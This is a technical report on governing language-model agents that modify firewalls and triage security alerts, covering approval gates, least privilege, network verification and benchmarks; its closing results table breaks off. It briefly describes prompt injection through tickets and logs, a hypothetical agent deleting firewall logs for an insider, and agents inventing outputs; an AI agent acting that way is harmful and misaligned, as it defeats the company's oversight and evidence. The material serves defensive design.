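# Governing LLM agents that change company networks and handle security tickets

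## How agents handle network changes and security tickets

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, works through a task by calling software tools and using each result to choose the next step. Companies now use such agents to change the firewalls, routers and cloud settings that determine which machines on a network can reach which others, and to decide which security alerts deserve a person's attention. A mistake in either job can cut off a service or let an attacker in, so a company that uses agents has to decide what safeguards to put between them and its live systems. Most of these safeguards, like the jobs themselves, existed long before the agents.

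### Firewall rules, routes and change tickets

A firewall is a device or program that uses a list of rules to control traffic between networks or machines with different security needs. NIST, the US standards institute, explains in its *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* that a basic rule can match a packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol, its source and destination ports, and the direction in which it crosses the firewall. A port number identifies a service on a machine; PostgreSQL databases, for example, usually use port 5432. The rule then allows or blocks the matching traffic. Some firewalls apply the first rule that matches and ignore the rest, so a broad rule near the top of the list can stop a more specific one below it from taking effect. NIST's general advice is to block all traffic that the organisation's policy does not expressly permit, which means someone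 has to request a connection for a new application before it can have one.

A routing configuration tells a router where to send traffic for each destination, and which routes to accept from its neighbours and pass on. Routers learn routes from one another, so a mistake in one can spread to others. Separate networks exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents in network and IT operations, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research showing that small policy errors in this protocol spread and had system-wide effects. Even if the final configuration is correct, the network can pass through an unsafe state when devices receive their updates in the wrong order. Customers of a cloud provider set much the same rules and routes through a software interface.

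NIST recommends formal change control for firewall rules. Most companies do this with change tickets, which record each requested change, its reason, its risk, the approvals and the outcome. Normally, one person requests a change and another approves it. An application team knows what its software needs and wants it soon, but has little reason to know what else a new opening in the firewall would expose, so the approver's job is to ask. Requiring a second person also prevents a careless or dishonest person, or someone using a hijacked account, from changing the network alone.

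### Alerts and triage

A security operations centre is the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. Detection tools on laptops, servers and mail systems send the team alerts about activity that may be an attack, such as a sign-in from a country the employee has never visited or a program that starts encrypting files. Software groups related alerts, adds details about the machine and the user, and opens a ticket. In first-level triage, an analyst either dismisses the ticket, which closes it without further investigation, or escalates it to a colleague who investigates. When an agent does the triage, it escalates the ticket to a human analyst.

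An analyst who receives a needless escalation loses time and notices the mistake, but a wrongly dismissed attack may go unnoticed until the damage appears. To measure the false-negative rate of triage, which is the share of real attacks it dismisses, someone has to review the dismissed tickets as well as the escalated ones.

Agents also have to work from poor data. Bilal and colleagues, writing about the neighbouring field of IT incidents, describe alerts as noisy and incomplete. They want triage and diagnosis to rest on tests that rule out weaker explanations, because a merely convincing explanation is easy to find. The same caution applies to language models, which readily produce convincing explanations.

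### How an agent uses tools, and how several agents divide the work

Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, divides the agent's loop into five operations. The program collects an observation, such as the text of a ticket or the output of a query, and then retrieves relevant material from memory. The model proposes an action, and a validator checks at least that its form is correct and its values are permitted. Finally, the program runs the chosen tool, which changes the environment and the memory, and the loop begins again. Xu models the proposal as a random draw from a probability distribution that depends on the observation and the memory. The same ticket can therefore lead to different proposals on different runs, which is the main reason to check a proposal before executing it.

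What an agent can do to a network depends on its tools. Bilal and colleagues sort these into tools that read (query a log, list the firewall's rules), tools that propose (draft a configuration change) and tools that execute. An agent without tools that execute cannot change a firewall, however badly it reasons, unless it persuades someone else to. Reading is also risky because tickets, manuals and log entries can contain text from outsiders, which an agent may wrongly treat as an instruction. This is called prompt injection, and it matters most when the same agent also has a tool that executes.

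One approach is to split the work among specialised agents, each with one role and the tools for it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend separate Orchestrator, Reader and Actuator roles with clear boundaries between them. They also suggest a secondary agent that checks each new task against policy before anything runs. For a firewall request, a coordinator divides up the job, an evidence gatherer looks up the existing rules with read-only access, an actor alone has permission to change them, and a reviewer checks the proposed rule against the request and the company's policy. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum background* describes a similar design for Australian government bodies, which ends with an action either completed or queued for approval.

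Dividing permissions between agents clearly improves security, because a hostile log entry that misleads the evidence gatherer does not by itself reach the firewall. It is less clear whether this division also catches mistakes, since the reviewer may know the network only through what the evidence gatherer reported. The six agencies describe a hypothetical failure in which one agent invents an output and later agents accept it as true.

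### One request, from ticket to live firewall

In September 2026 Red Hat, which sells automation software, published a complete workflow for a routine request. An application team wants its client machine, at address 10.10.10.5, to reach a database server at 10.20.20.5 on port 5432. Red Hat's Ansible Automation Platform connects four systems: ServiceNow, which holds the tickets; GitHub, which stores the intended firewall configuration as files; a language model; and two Palo Alto Networks firewalls. Ansible calls the model, stores the passwords and runs the scripts, while the model never connects to a device or receives a credential. Ansible also fixes the order of the steps, so the model has less freedom than an agent that picks its own tools.

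The table follows the request through Red Hat's eleven steps. The possible errors are inferences from the design, and Red Hat does not report that any of them occurred.

| Step | What happens | Error that could enter | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ansible detects the ServiceNow request | Wrong address or port; no real need for the access | The engineer at step 6, by questioning the request |
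| 2–3 | Ansible compares the live firewalls with the stored configuration and updates the ticket | An earlier edit by hand that nobody recorded | The comparison itself: on a mismatch the workflow stops |
| 4 | The model traces the traffic path and proposes rules | Wrong path; misread existing rule; new rule too broad or too narrow | The engineer at step 6 |
| 5 | Ansible opens a pull request, a proposed edit to the stored files, with the model's analysis and reasons | Persuasive reasons for a wrong rule | The engineer, by checking the rule against the network as well as the reasons |
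| 6 | An engineer approves the pull request (first human gate) | Hasty approval | The board at step 8 |
| 7 | Ansible creates the change request, with a summary of risk, impact and rollback by the model | Understated risk; unworkable rollback plan | The board at step 8 |
| 8 | The Change Advisory Board, a standing group that approves changes, consents (second human gate) | Reliance on a faulty summary | Validation at step 9, if the rule fails to work |
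| 9 | Ansible deploys and validates the rules | A firewall that has changed since step 2; success on only one of two firewalls | Validation, followed by step 10 |
| 10 | If deployment fails, Ansible runs the rollback, which returns the firewalls to their earlier state | Incomplete rollback | The comparison at step 2 of the next request |
| 11 | After success, Ansible merges the pull request and updates ServiceNow | A rule that works but allows too much becomes the official configuration | No later step; only a periodic review of the rules |

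Suppose a request names one client machine, but the model proposes a rule that admits the client's whole network segment. The database connection works, so the connection test passes and the application team is satisfied. The team would notice a rule that was too narrow, because the connection would fail. Once Ansible has merged the pull request, the broad rule is part of the intended state, and the comparison at step 2 treats it as correct from then on. Catching it therefore depends almost entirely on the two human gates.

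Those gates are less independent than their number suggests. The engineer sees the proposed rule itself, along with the path analysis and the model's rationale, and the board reads a change request in which the same model describes the scope and risk. If the model has mistaken the path, both sets of documents can repeat the mistake. The published sequence also compares the live and stored configurations only once, near the start, and a request may wait days for the board. If someone edits a firewall in the meantime and the deployment script doesn't repeat the comparison, the new rule will be applied to a configuration that no one reviewed.

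The workflow ends without a change when the traffic is already allowed, when the request conflicts with an existing policy, when the model cannot determine the network's layout, or when the firewalls have no definition for the application that uses the requested port. Red Hat could have automated the creation of that definition too, but chose to leave it to an engineer so that a person keeps control of the security boundary.

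Red Hat's demonstration shows that a company can build such a system. The lab consists of two virtual firewalls, one router and two small Linux machines, and it covers three cases. In the first, existing rules partly allow the path, and the model proposes one rule on one firewall. In the second, no rule allows the path, and the model proposes rules on both firewalls. In the third, the application is undefined, and the workflow stops. Red Hat gives no figures for how often the model proposes a wrong rule or how often an engineer notices the mistake.

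Such gates can also be used without a language model. *Network Automation Pipelines* (Howe, 2025) presents a similar route from ticket to Palo Alto firewall with no AI. The requester fills in a form with the devices, the type of change and the rollback. After manual or automatic approval, a script uses the form's fields as its settings and does a dry run, which shows the differences before the real change. In Red Hat's version, the model does the analysis needed to turn a plain request into exact rules. This saves an engineer work, but it makes the model, rather than the form, the most likely source of error. Red Hat's eleven steps do not include a dry run.

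### From approved proposal to live change

Two 2026 surveys of network operations focus mainly on what happens between a good proposal and a change to the network. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms for this stage. Commit authority is the power to approve a proposal for the live network. Governed execution is the controlled path from the approved proposal to the operational change, including validation, authorisation, deployment through established control systems, monitoring, rollback and record-keeping. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues think the available evidence does not yet support giving agents authority over that whole path.

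They derive four requirements from the operator's position. The component that writes proposals must not have the authority to commit changes. Proposals must be in a form that software can check against policies and safety conditions, which rules out free text. Deployment must be controlled, with monitoring and a way to roll back changes. The records must connect each request to its inputs, check results, actions and outcome. A proposal that fails a check goes back to the model with the reasons. One that passes goes to the existing controllers, in stages where that makes sense, so that a fault shows up on a few devices before it reaches the rest.

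Bilal and colleagues call the boundary between proposing and executing a change the "verification wall". They treat each gate in it as a function that takes the proposed action, the evidence the agent collected, the company's policies and a set of invariants, and returns allow or deny. Invariants are properties that must hold after every change, such as having no route from the internet to the payroll system. Even a faultless gate guarantees only the properties somebody wrote down, for the network as the gate's model represents it. That guarantee can fail if the evidence is stale or a device does not carry out the approved change correctly. Red Hat's workflow relies on the language model and the two human gates to judge new rules before deployment. Its published steps do not include network verification, the mathematical analysis of which traffic a configuration allows.

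The same survey proposes what a human reviewer should receive instead of a chat transcript: the exact change, its preconditions, the required checks, a plan for trying the change on a small part of the system, the conditions and steps for rollback, and pointers to the tool results behind the proposal. Of the 13 operational systems in the survey, eight only read and diagnose, and five propose changes or carry out limited ones. None of the studies of these systems evaluated the full chain of proposal, independent verification, execution and rollback. The count covers literature up to August 2026 and will miss systems that companies run without publishing anything about them, so it describes research better than practice.

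### Degrees of human involvement

How much a person decides varies along a scale with four main positions, which apply to both kinds of work.

| Degree | A request to open a port | A security alert |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The agent drafts a rule; an engineer decides and enters it | The agent gives an assessment; an analyst decides |
| Prior approval | The change takes effect only after a person consents | An analyst confirms each dismissal before the ticket closes |
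| Review afterwards | The port opens at once; an engineer checks the change later | The ticket closes at once; an analyst later re-examines all dismissals or a sample |
| No review | The port opens, and nobody looks unless something breaks | The ticket closes, and nobody looks unless an attack comes to light |

Red Hat's workflow requires prior approval twice. Zhang and colleagues use a finer, five-level scale for control in general. At C0, people select and approve every substantive action, and at C1, the system proposes actions and waits for consent. These levels correspond roughly to the first two rows. A C2 system handles routine tasks within set limits and escalates unusual ones, a C3 system acts more widely without approval for each action, and a C4 system governs itself within a declared domain. From C2 upwards, the scale measures how much authority the system has, but not whether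 anyone reads the record afterwards.

That omission is serious for triage. An agent that escalates doubtful alerts and closes the rest looks well supervised, because people handle everything it escalates. But its false negatives are all among the tickets it closed, so unless somebody samples those, nobody reviews its worst mistakes. A company may then believe it has chosen C2 when it actually has the arrangement in the bottom row of the table.

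One form of live supervision is called human-on-the-loop. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum introduction* uses the term for a system that runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. A person can interrupt an action halfway if they can keep up, but six agencies warn in the Australian Signals Directorate guidance that agents can outpace human monitoring.

### Who may act, and who answers for it

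A company that has chosen a degree of involvement must still settle other governance questions, starting with who may act. The standard answer is least privilege, which gives each agent only the access its current task requires. The agencies use a hypothetical case to show the risk of giving more. A company gives an agent wide write access so that it can install security patches. An insider with no special rights asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and the evidence in the logs is lost. The insider has used the agent's access, a pattern that security engineers call the confused deputy. Permissions can also become outdated, so the agencies want the system to check them at each request. If it checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old consent.

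An agent should not decide what gets checked before it acts or who does the checking, because an agent that underestimates the danger of a change will also underestimate the need to ask. The agencies insist that designers or operators decide when human approval is necessary. They propose classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For moderate stakes, they accept agreement among several agents; for high stakes, they also want a person's approval. Opening a port between two internal servers and opening one to the whole internet belong in different classes, even though the rules may differ by only a few characters.

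Somebody also needs a way to stop or undo what the agent does. Stopping can be partly automated. Bilal and colleagues list conditions under which an agent should halt and hand over, including a spent budget of tool calls, missing evidence, a failed gate and observations that keep contradicting each other. Undoing is harder because reversing an action may not reverse its harm. Removing a bad rule restores the firewall, but it does not retrieve data that an intruder copied while the port was open. Reopening a dismissed ticket does not recover the time an attacker had to act. Reviewing actions afterwards is therefore reasonable only if their harm stays small until the review.

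Assigning responsibility is the hardest of these problems when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an error that emerges from a chain of planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow view and its own log, so that investigators struggle to tell which component or design choice caused it. They want companies to set out in their policies who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. In the port request, responsibility could fall on the application team that asked for the change, the engineer and the board who approved it, and the people who built the workflow and chose the model. Red Hat's system logs every automation job, including who ran it and what it did, and GitHub and ServiceNow record the approvals. An investigator can learn from these records who approved the rule, but they will seldom show whether the engineer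 had the time and information to see what was wrong with it.

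## What can be proved about a change before it is applied

Engineers who approve firewall rules usually judge a rule's effect by reading it, which is difficult when the rule interacts with hundreds of older ones. Network verification calculates the effect. A program works out from the configuration files which traffic the network would carry. It then searches all possible packets, not only those somebody sends in a connection test, for one that breaks a stated requirement. If no such packet exists, the requirement holds for all traffic, at least in the program's model of the network.

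### How a verifier searches every possible packet

Much of this work goes back to Batfish, a tool that researchers began building in the early 2010s. The first paper about it, *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis* (2015), applied Batfish to two large university networks and found many violations of three basic properties. The operators confirmed that most of the violations were configuration errors.

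*Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes the current version of Batfish, which they developed into a commercial product. Batfish first translates each device's configuration into a common format, because every manufacturer has its own language. It then simulates the routing protocols, for a given set of working links and a given set of routes from outside, until the routers' tables stop changing. From the tables and the firewall rules, it builds a graph and labels each connection with the set of packets that can cross it. To find which packets can get from A to B, Batfish starts with all packets at A and moves them along the connections, keeping only those that each label allows. It continues until the sets of packets stop changing, then returns the set that has reached B.

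A program cannot check every packet individually, since the source and destination addresses alone allow 2⁶⁴ combinations. Batfish instead groups packets that the network treats alike. It stores each group as a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the packet header in which branches with the same outcome merge. Describing all packets addressed to 10.20.20.0 through 10.20.20.255 takes only 24 tests, one for each bit that these addresses share. To check a property, Batfish intersects the set of packets that arrive with the set that the property forbids. If the intersection is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, any packet in it is a counterexample, and Batfish displays one with the rules applied along its path. The original version used a solver for this last search, a general program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, and some newer verifiers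 still do.

The current version checks properties 12 times faster than the original on one campus network, and computes the forwarding tables about 1,500 times faster. The largest of the 11 real networks that Brown and colleagues measured has 2,735 devices, and a laptop finished its whole analysis, with 100 queries, in about five minutes. At that speed, a company with a network that size could check every change an agent proposes.

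Engineers run Batfish on proposed changes, on regular snapshots of working networks, and on designs for networks not yet built. Brown and colleagues describe an engineer who planned to change two border devices and discovered, after several rounds of checking, that ten needed changes. Most organisations still do not check changes automatically, mainly because engineers make them by hand. The exact commands may not exist until an engineer logs in to the router and types them, so there is nothing to analyse beforehand. An agent that drafts the full change in advance, as the model does in Red Hat's workflow, removes that obstacle.

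### What one new rule lets through

In Red Hat's port request, a client at 10.10.10.5 needs to reach the database at 10.20.20.5 on port 5432. Suppose the firewall in front of the database has these three rules and applies the first one that matches.

| Order | Action | Source | Destination | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | 10.10.10.128 to 10.10.10.255 | 10.20.20.5, all ports | Keeps contractors' machines out |
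| 2 | Permit | 10.10.10.20 | 10.20.20.5, port 5432 | Lets a reporting server in |
| 3 | Deny | Any | Any | Blocks everything else |

The traffic that a rule decides depends on the rules above it. Let *R*ₖ be the packets that fit rule *k* taken alone. Some of them never get as far as rule *k*, because an earlier rule has already matched them. Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations with Natural Language Intents*, call the remainder the rule's truly matched flows:

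*T*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (*T*₁ ∪ … ∪ *T*ₖ₋₁), with *T*₁ = *R*₁.

The firewall's permitted traffic, *P*, is the union of *T*ₖ over all the permit rules. Let *Q* be the traffic that the ticket requests. The newly permitted traffic is *N* = *P*(after) − *P*(before), and a change is correct if it meets three conditions:

- *Q* ⊆ *P*(after), so the requested traffic gets through.
- *N* ⊆ *Q*, so the change opens nothing that the ticket did not request.
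- *P*(before) − *P*(after) = ∅, so no existing traffic loses its access.

Together these amount to a single equation, *P*(after) = *P*(before) ∪ *Q*.

Now suppose the agent writes a rule for the client's whole segment, 10.10.10.0 to 10.10.10.255, and places it just above rule 3. All the traffic goes to one port on one machine, so we only need to count source addresses. The new rule fits 256 of them. Rule 1 already matches 128 and rule 2 matches one more, which leaves 127. Rule 3 used to block all of these, so *N* contains the one address requested in the ticket and 126 others. A verifier would return one of those 126, say 10.10.10.6, as its counterexample. The table compares this proposal with three others.

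| Proposed source | Position of the new rule | Newly permitted addresses | Outside the ticket | Client can connect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole segment | Between rules 2 and 3 | 127 | 126 | Yes |
| Whole segment | Above rule 1 | 255 | 254 | Yes |
| 10.10.10.5 only | Below rule 3 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 10.10.10.5 only | Between rules 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

A rule's effect depends on its position in the list as well as its content. According to Ding and colleagues, operators commonly insert new rules at the top, which here would also let in the 128 contractor addresses that rule 1 is meant to block. The third proposal has the right content, but rule 3 comes first and matches all of its packets, so it has no effect. Because it opens no access, a gate that checked only for excess access would approve it. The first condition catches the mistake, and so does a simpler Batfish check that every line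 of a filter matches at least some packets. Of the mistakes here, a connection test finds only this one.

Batfish's *Provably safe ACL and firewall rule changes* runs nearly the same test on a router's access control list, an ordered list of rules like the one above. The engineer wants to open web traffic to a block of 32 addresses but types /26 instead of /27, which doubles the block to 64. The first two checks confirm that the old rules blocked the intended traffic and that the new rules permit it. The third searches for any other packet whose treatment has changed and finds one addressed to 18.18.18.32, the first address outside the intended block. The tutorial calls the corrected change "completely correct", which is true only for that list on that router.

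Traffic often has to pass several firewalls and arrives only if all of them permit it. An overly broad rule on one firewall may have no effect while a second firewall blocks the extra traffic, but it may become dangerous when someone changes the second firewall. The comparison is therefore worth making both for each device and for the whole network. Batfish's *Introduction to Forwarding Change Validation* describes queries for the whole-network comparison.

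### Agents that draft, check and repair

Language models often fail to produce a complete and harmless network change in one attempt. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair*, Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 231 faulty configurations of synthetic networks and used Batfish to compare each repaired network with the healthy original. The best model fully repaired 25% of them, and the repairs often broke something that had worked. Protogeros and colleagues conclude that models need iterative verification, in which a checker tests each draft change and the model uses any failures to revise it.

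In *GraphCue for SDN Configuration Code Synthesis*, Qi, Yu and Huang (2025) tested GraphCue on 628 configuration tasks. GraphCue gives the model a similar solved case and structured instructions, starts the drafted network in software containers, runs tests, and returns any failures to the model for another attempt. It passed 54.0% of the tasks within 5 rounds and 88.2% within 20. An agent with the same tests and number of rounds, but without the solved case or structured instructions, reached 53.8%, so feedback from a checker evidently does not make up for poor information at the start.

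A pass in GraphCue means that a draft passed a trial run, which includes reachability tests between selected endpoints. A draft can pass these tests and still be wrong elsewhere, and the risk grows with repeated attempts because an agent with 20 attempts has 20 chances to produce such a draft. If the budget runs out before a draft passes, GraphCue outputs its best attempt with a report of what failed. A company that used such a loop with a live network would have to make sure that nothing deploys this failed draft automatically.

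Somebody also has to write down the properties to check. *MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to derive them for a system that answers questions about a network, and plans changes such as adding a switch, by writing Python code that works on a graph of the network. A program reads simple invariants from the graph, such as which kinds of equipment can contain which others. For the rest, engineers supply about a dozen sample queries with correct answers. When the model gets one wrong, a language model turns the failure into a rule in plain English and a short test program, which an engineer reviews. In operation, MeshAgent includes the relevant rules in the prompt, runs the model's code in isolation, applies the tests, and returns any errors to the model for up to five rounds of repair. It declines to answer if the code still fails or if a confidence score is too low.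 The score averages the consistency of the model's outputs and the share of repair rounds left unused.

On 240 benchmark queries, MeshAgent was right on 91% overall and on 98% of those it answered. Without the invariants, the figures were 74% and 85%. In a user study, 20 people, 15 of them interns at a network company, wrote 200 queries. MeshAgent was right on 85% of these overall and on 96% of those it answered. Zhou and colleagues then used the queries it had declined to write more invariants, and overall accuracy rose to 99%. The 99% is weak evidence of accuracy on new queries, because some of the test queries had been used to improve the system.

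MeshAgent's invariants are useful tests, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system offers no formal guarantee and that they can judge whether a set of invariants is complete only by trying it out. MeshAgent also works on a graph of the network, so its results do not carry over directly to firewall configurations. The tests themselves can also be wrong. One example in the paper is meant to confirm that every piece of equipment sits inside the right kind of container. As printed, it returns success at the first correctly placed piece, so it would miss a misplaced one later in the list.

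Much of the difficulty in adding firewall rules comes from the rules already in place. One university operator told Ding and colleagues that its team deploys new rules first and resolves conflicts when users complain. Their system, Xumi, uses a language model to turn a request such as "block ChatGPT in the exam areas" into exact rules, with the help of a table that links local names to addresses. After an engineer approves the translation, ordinary code looks for existing rules that treat the same traffic in the opposite way. It ignores traffic that an earlier rule has already decided and skips any filter that the traffic never crosses. These two corrections made detection 3.33 times as accurate, on average, as looking only for rules that overlap. The engineer then decides which of the conflicting flows should keep their old treatment.

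Ding and colleagues decided against Batfish for this step because verification tools can stop at the first place where traffic fails, while an engineer resolving conflicts needs to see every failure. Their concern is reasonable, since a packet that the first firewall drops never reaches the second in the analysis. A company could avoid this by running the single-filter check on every device along the route, though Ding and colleagues expect that to be slow when a request covers many flows.

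Xumi's weakest step is the translation. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated 98.5% of requests correctly on the first attempt for a synthetic network of 41 routers, 90% for one of 171 routers, and 36% for one of 1,026. The description of the largest network exceeded the model's input limit, but many newer models have higher limits. Every translation was correct after at most three rounds of feedback, but the reviewers kept giving feedback until it was correct, so the result assumes a reviewer who notices every mistake.

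*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (Taghiyev and Aslanbayli, 2025) limits the model's part further. The model fills in a structured form with fields such as action, source, destination and protocol, and a fixed program converts the form into commands for a Palo Alto firewall. About 85% of the hand-written test cases came out exactly right. Only one of the prototype's four checks, the "Safety Gate", can stop a rule. It rejects rules that allow traffic from anywhere to anywhere, and rules with missing zones, addresses or protocols. The prototype also runs Batfish, but only to find faulty syntax and undefined references. The paper leaves reachability queries for future work. The rule that admits a whole segment to the database would pass both the Safety Gate and Batfish, because it names a source, a destination and a protocol, and its syntax is correct.

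### Mathematical analysis and trial runs

The alternative to analysis is to test the change in an emulator, which runs the router software on virtual machines. Research on language models uses this method more often. *Network Self-Configuration based on Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (Lira, Caicedo and Da Fonseca, 2025) compares nine earlier systems and benchmarks. Six use emulation or simulation, and one uses verification.

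An emulator reproduces quirks of the real software that a verifier's model may lack, but each run shows the network in only one state. Operators also need to know whether the network stays safe when links fail. The largest network that Brown and colleagues measured has 40,126 links, so testing every pair of simultaneous link failures would take about 805 million runs. Batfish is less limited because its searches cover all packets, but its routing simulation still starts from one given set of outside routes and working links. Some other verifiers express the routing protocols as a logical formula and can cover all failures at once, but only for the features encoded in the formula.

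That encoding is the bottleneck. *Self-evolving network verifiers* (Protogeros, Schneider and Vanbever, 2026) cites a survey in which network operators' most frequent objection to verification was that the tools did not support the protocols and features they used. The researchers had a coding agent extend a small verifier while a second agent wrote new test cases. For each case, a trusted reference computed the correct routes, and the verifier had to accept those routes and rule out all others. The coding agent added three missing features for $19 to $42 per run, and each finished version agreed with the reference on all of its 544 to 648 tests. At one point the coding agent had followed the published standard for choosing between routes, but the tests showed that the reference applied two of the tie-breaking steps in the opposite order.

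This result is promising but does not yet justify relying on such a verifier as the only check. For two of the three features the reference was Batfish, which is itself a model, and only the third used emulated routers. Versions that had passed all the initial tests failed newly written ones, and nobody knows how many errors remain when the second agent can no longer come up with new tests. Hand-built verifiers have this problem too. Brown and colleagues found that most of Batfish's inaccuracies came from undocumented behaviour, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to an undefined routing policy. They now build small test networks with unusual settings on real or emulated devices and compare the results with the model every day.

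A company can likewise use both methods, with a verifier checking every proposal against all packets and an emulator then trying out the changes that involve unfamiliar features. In very large networks, even the first step can be too slow. Ding reports in *Towards Intelligent Network Configuration Management with LLMs* that full verification of a large cloud takes more than four hours, while its configuration changes every hour. Ding therefore lets a language model choose which routers to verify. If the model leaves out a router that matters, the proof covers the wrong part of the network. Ding has so far tested the method on only one type of change, in 20 runs.

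### Reviewers written as code

InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* argues that a program with fixed rules should decide whether a change goes ahead, rather than a language model with instructions in a prompt. It is an engineer's account of a system in a telecom operator's 5G network, where a reviewer agent passes each proposal to OPA, a program that evaluates written policies. A configuration change goes ahead automatically only if it has passed validation, puts at most 0.3% of customer traffic at risk, is reversible, and has a confidence of at least 0.8. Changes to sensitive equipment always go to an analyst, as does any proposal that no rule covers.

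When code is used to approve or block a change, it gives the same result for the same input, whereas a language model may not. Engineers can test the policy code, record its versions, and see exactly what an edit changed. A sentence hidden in a ticket cannot change how the code applies the policy, although it may still influence the agent that supplies the code's input.

In the InfoQ design, the agent that proposes a change also estimates how much traffic the change puts at risk and how likely the proposal is to be correct. These estimates are the design's weak point, because an agent that has misunderstood a firewall rule will probably get both wrong, and the policy will then apply an exact threshold to bad numbers. A better input for network changes is the newly permitted traffic, which a verifier can compute from the configuration. The policy can then require that the change permit only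 the traffic the ticket asks for.

Policies in code can also have gaps. The InfoQ system has a second program, Kyverno, which checks the form of each change to the operator's Kubernetes cluster, the platform that runs its software. One published rule is meant to block network policies that admit traffic from everywhere. It counts the sources listed in a policy and rejects the policy if there are none, because an empty list admits everyone. But a policy whose only source is the range 0.0.0.0/0 also admits every IPv4 address, and it passes because it lists one source. The engineer behind the system underestimated how long it would take to find the right constraints, and advises readers to treat any constraint as insufficient until someone has tried to get around it.

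A language model can still be useful as an additional reviewer. It can notice that the reason in a ticket doesn't fit the access requested, which is hard to express as a policy. It should be able to block or escalate a change, but never to overrule a failed check.

### From the ticket to a formal property

A proof covers only the properties that somebody stated. The calculation above would therefore approve a rule that matches its ticket exactly, even if the ticket was a bad idea. Permanent invariants catch some of these cases, but the proof does not cover side effects that nobody anticipated. Benchmarks can miss them too. NetConfArena, for example, leaves some side effects untested.

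Even a simple requirement can be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues point out that "set A of hosts should reach set B" could mean that every host in A reaches every host in B, or at least one host in B, or several other things. A requirement can also be too strict. A check that A reaches B "for all packets" will fail because of packets with forged source addresses, which the network should drop. If engineers see too many such violations, they may overlook a real one. Batfish therefore offers narrow queries for common tasks and excludes unlikely packets by default. This makes it easier to use, but the default guarantee doesn't cover all traffic.

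The more serious risk is that the agent misreads the ticket and then bases both the rule and the property on that misreading. Suppose it takes "the client" to mean the client's whole segment, so *Q* contains all 256 addresses. If the new rule goes at the top of the list, all three conditions hold and the verifier finds no excess access. The proof is valid, but the property allows access that the ticket did not request.

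For a port request, this is avoidable. If the ticket has separate fields for the source, destination and port, as the form in Howe's pipeline could, a script can copy them into *Q* without a model. A request such as "let the sales team see the new reports" has no such fields, so somebody has to decide which machines and services it means. No verifier can prove that decision correct. The translation results from Xumi and from Taghiyev and Aslanbayli suggest that models often decide correctly, but not reliably enough to skip a person's confirmation. Confirming the decision would at least be easier than reading firewall code, because *Q* and any traffic outside it can be described in a few lines of plain language.

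When a change conflicts with an old rule, the engineer has to know why the rule exists before overriding it. Ding is working on a system that infers the purpose of existing access from address records, configurations and the history of changes. In preliminary tests, it identified the purpose exactly in 71% of cases. At that rate, an agent that relied on it would be at least partly wrong about the purpose of more than a quarter of the rules it considered overriding.

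Finally, the network may not match the files that the verifier analysed. According to Brown and colleagues, changes made outside the normal process are common in most networks, so the deployment script should repeat the analysis on the live configuration immediately before applying the change. The checking software can also fail. In Facebook's outage of October 2021, a bug in an audit tool let a harmful command through. The live network must therefore still be tested after deployment, and the tests should include a few connections that the firewall ought to block, such as one from 10.10.10.6 to the database.

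## Tests of agents that configure networks

Network verification can show that one proposed change is correct, but not how often an agent will propose correct changes. To measure that, researchers give agents tasks on emulated networks and count the successes. Early benchmarks focused on grading finished answers. NetConfEval tests whether a model can turn requirements into specifications or commands, mostly by comparing its text with prepared answers. NetLLMBench runs the finished commands in an emulator, mainly to grade them. Newer tests let the agent inspect the network, change it, see the effect and correct its mistakes, as an engineer would.

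### How NetConfArena works

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, gave an agent control of a small emulated network whose routers run real manufacturers' software. The agent receives a plan of the network and a list of goals in plain language. On each turn, up to a maximum of 20, it can take one of five actions: read the configuration of chosen routers, apply configuration commands, run diagnostic commands such as a ping, wait while the routers exchange routes, or submit the result. A program then runs tests that the agent has never seen. The tests check the network's behaviour, such as which neighbour a router uses to reach a given destination, because many different sets of commands can produce the same correct behaviour.

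The tasks come from manufacturers' manuals, public tutorials and practice labs. A language model turned this material into 96 templates, each with a starting network, goals and tests. People reviewed the templates, and scripts confirmed in the emulator that a reference solution passes the tests. Each template yields five tasks with different addresses, router names and other details, which makes a memorised answer less useful. Liu and colleagues ran the resulting 480 tasks on two Qwen3 models from Alibaba and two stronger models from DeepSeek, V4-Flash and V4-Pro. They tested each model with and without its thinking mode, in which it reasons longer before it acts, giving eight settings and 3,840 runs.

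One successful run shows why the interaction matters. The network had four routers, Aria, Brick, Core and Eason. One goal was to steer traffic for one address range into Core through a particular port, and another was to make a different range unreachable from Eason only. For the second goal, the agent changed the routes that Core sends to Aria, which cut off Aria instead of Eason. The new command also replaced the one that served the first goal, because a router keeps only one such setting per port and direction. Core reported no error. The agent found both problems by checking the routing tables and Core's configuration. It undid the command, put the restriction on Eason, checked everything again and submitted on turn 19, and all the hidden tests passed.

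On a live network, Aria's users would have lost their connection for several turns, including a 30-second wait. The pass does not reflect this outage because the hidden tests check only the final state.

### Passes, scores and wrong submissions

| Model | Thinking | Average test score | Tasks passed | Submitted, correct | Submitted, wrong | Submitted without trying | Out of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
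| Qwen3-8B | Off | 0.337 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 12.1% | 0% | 83.3% |
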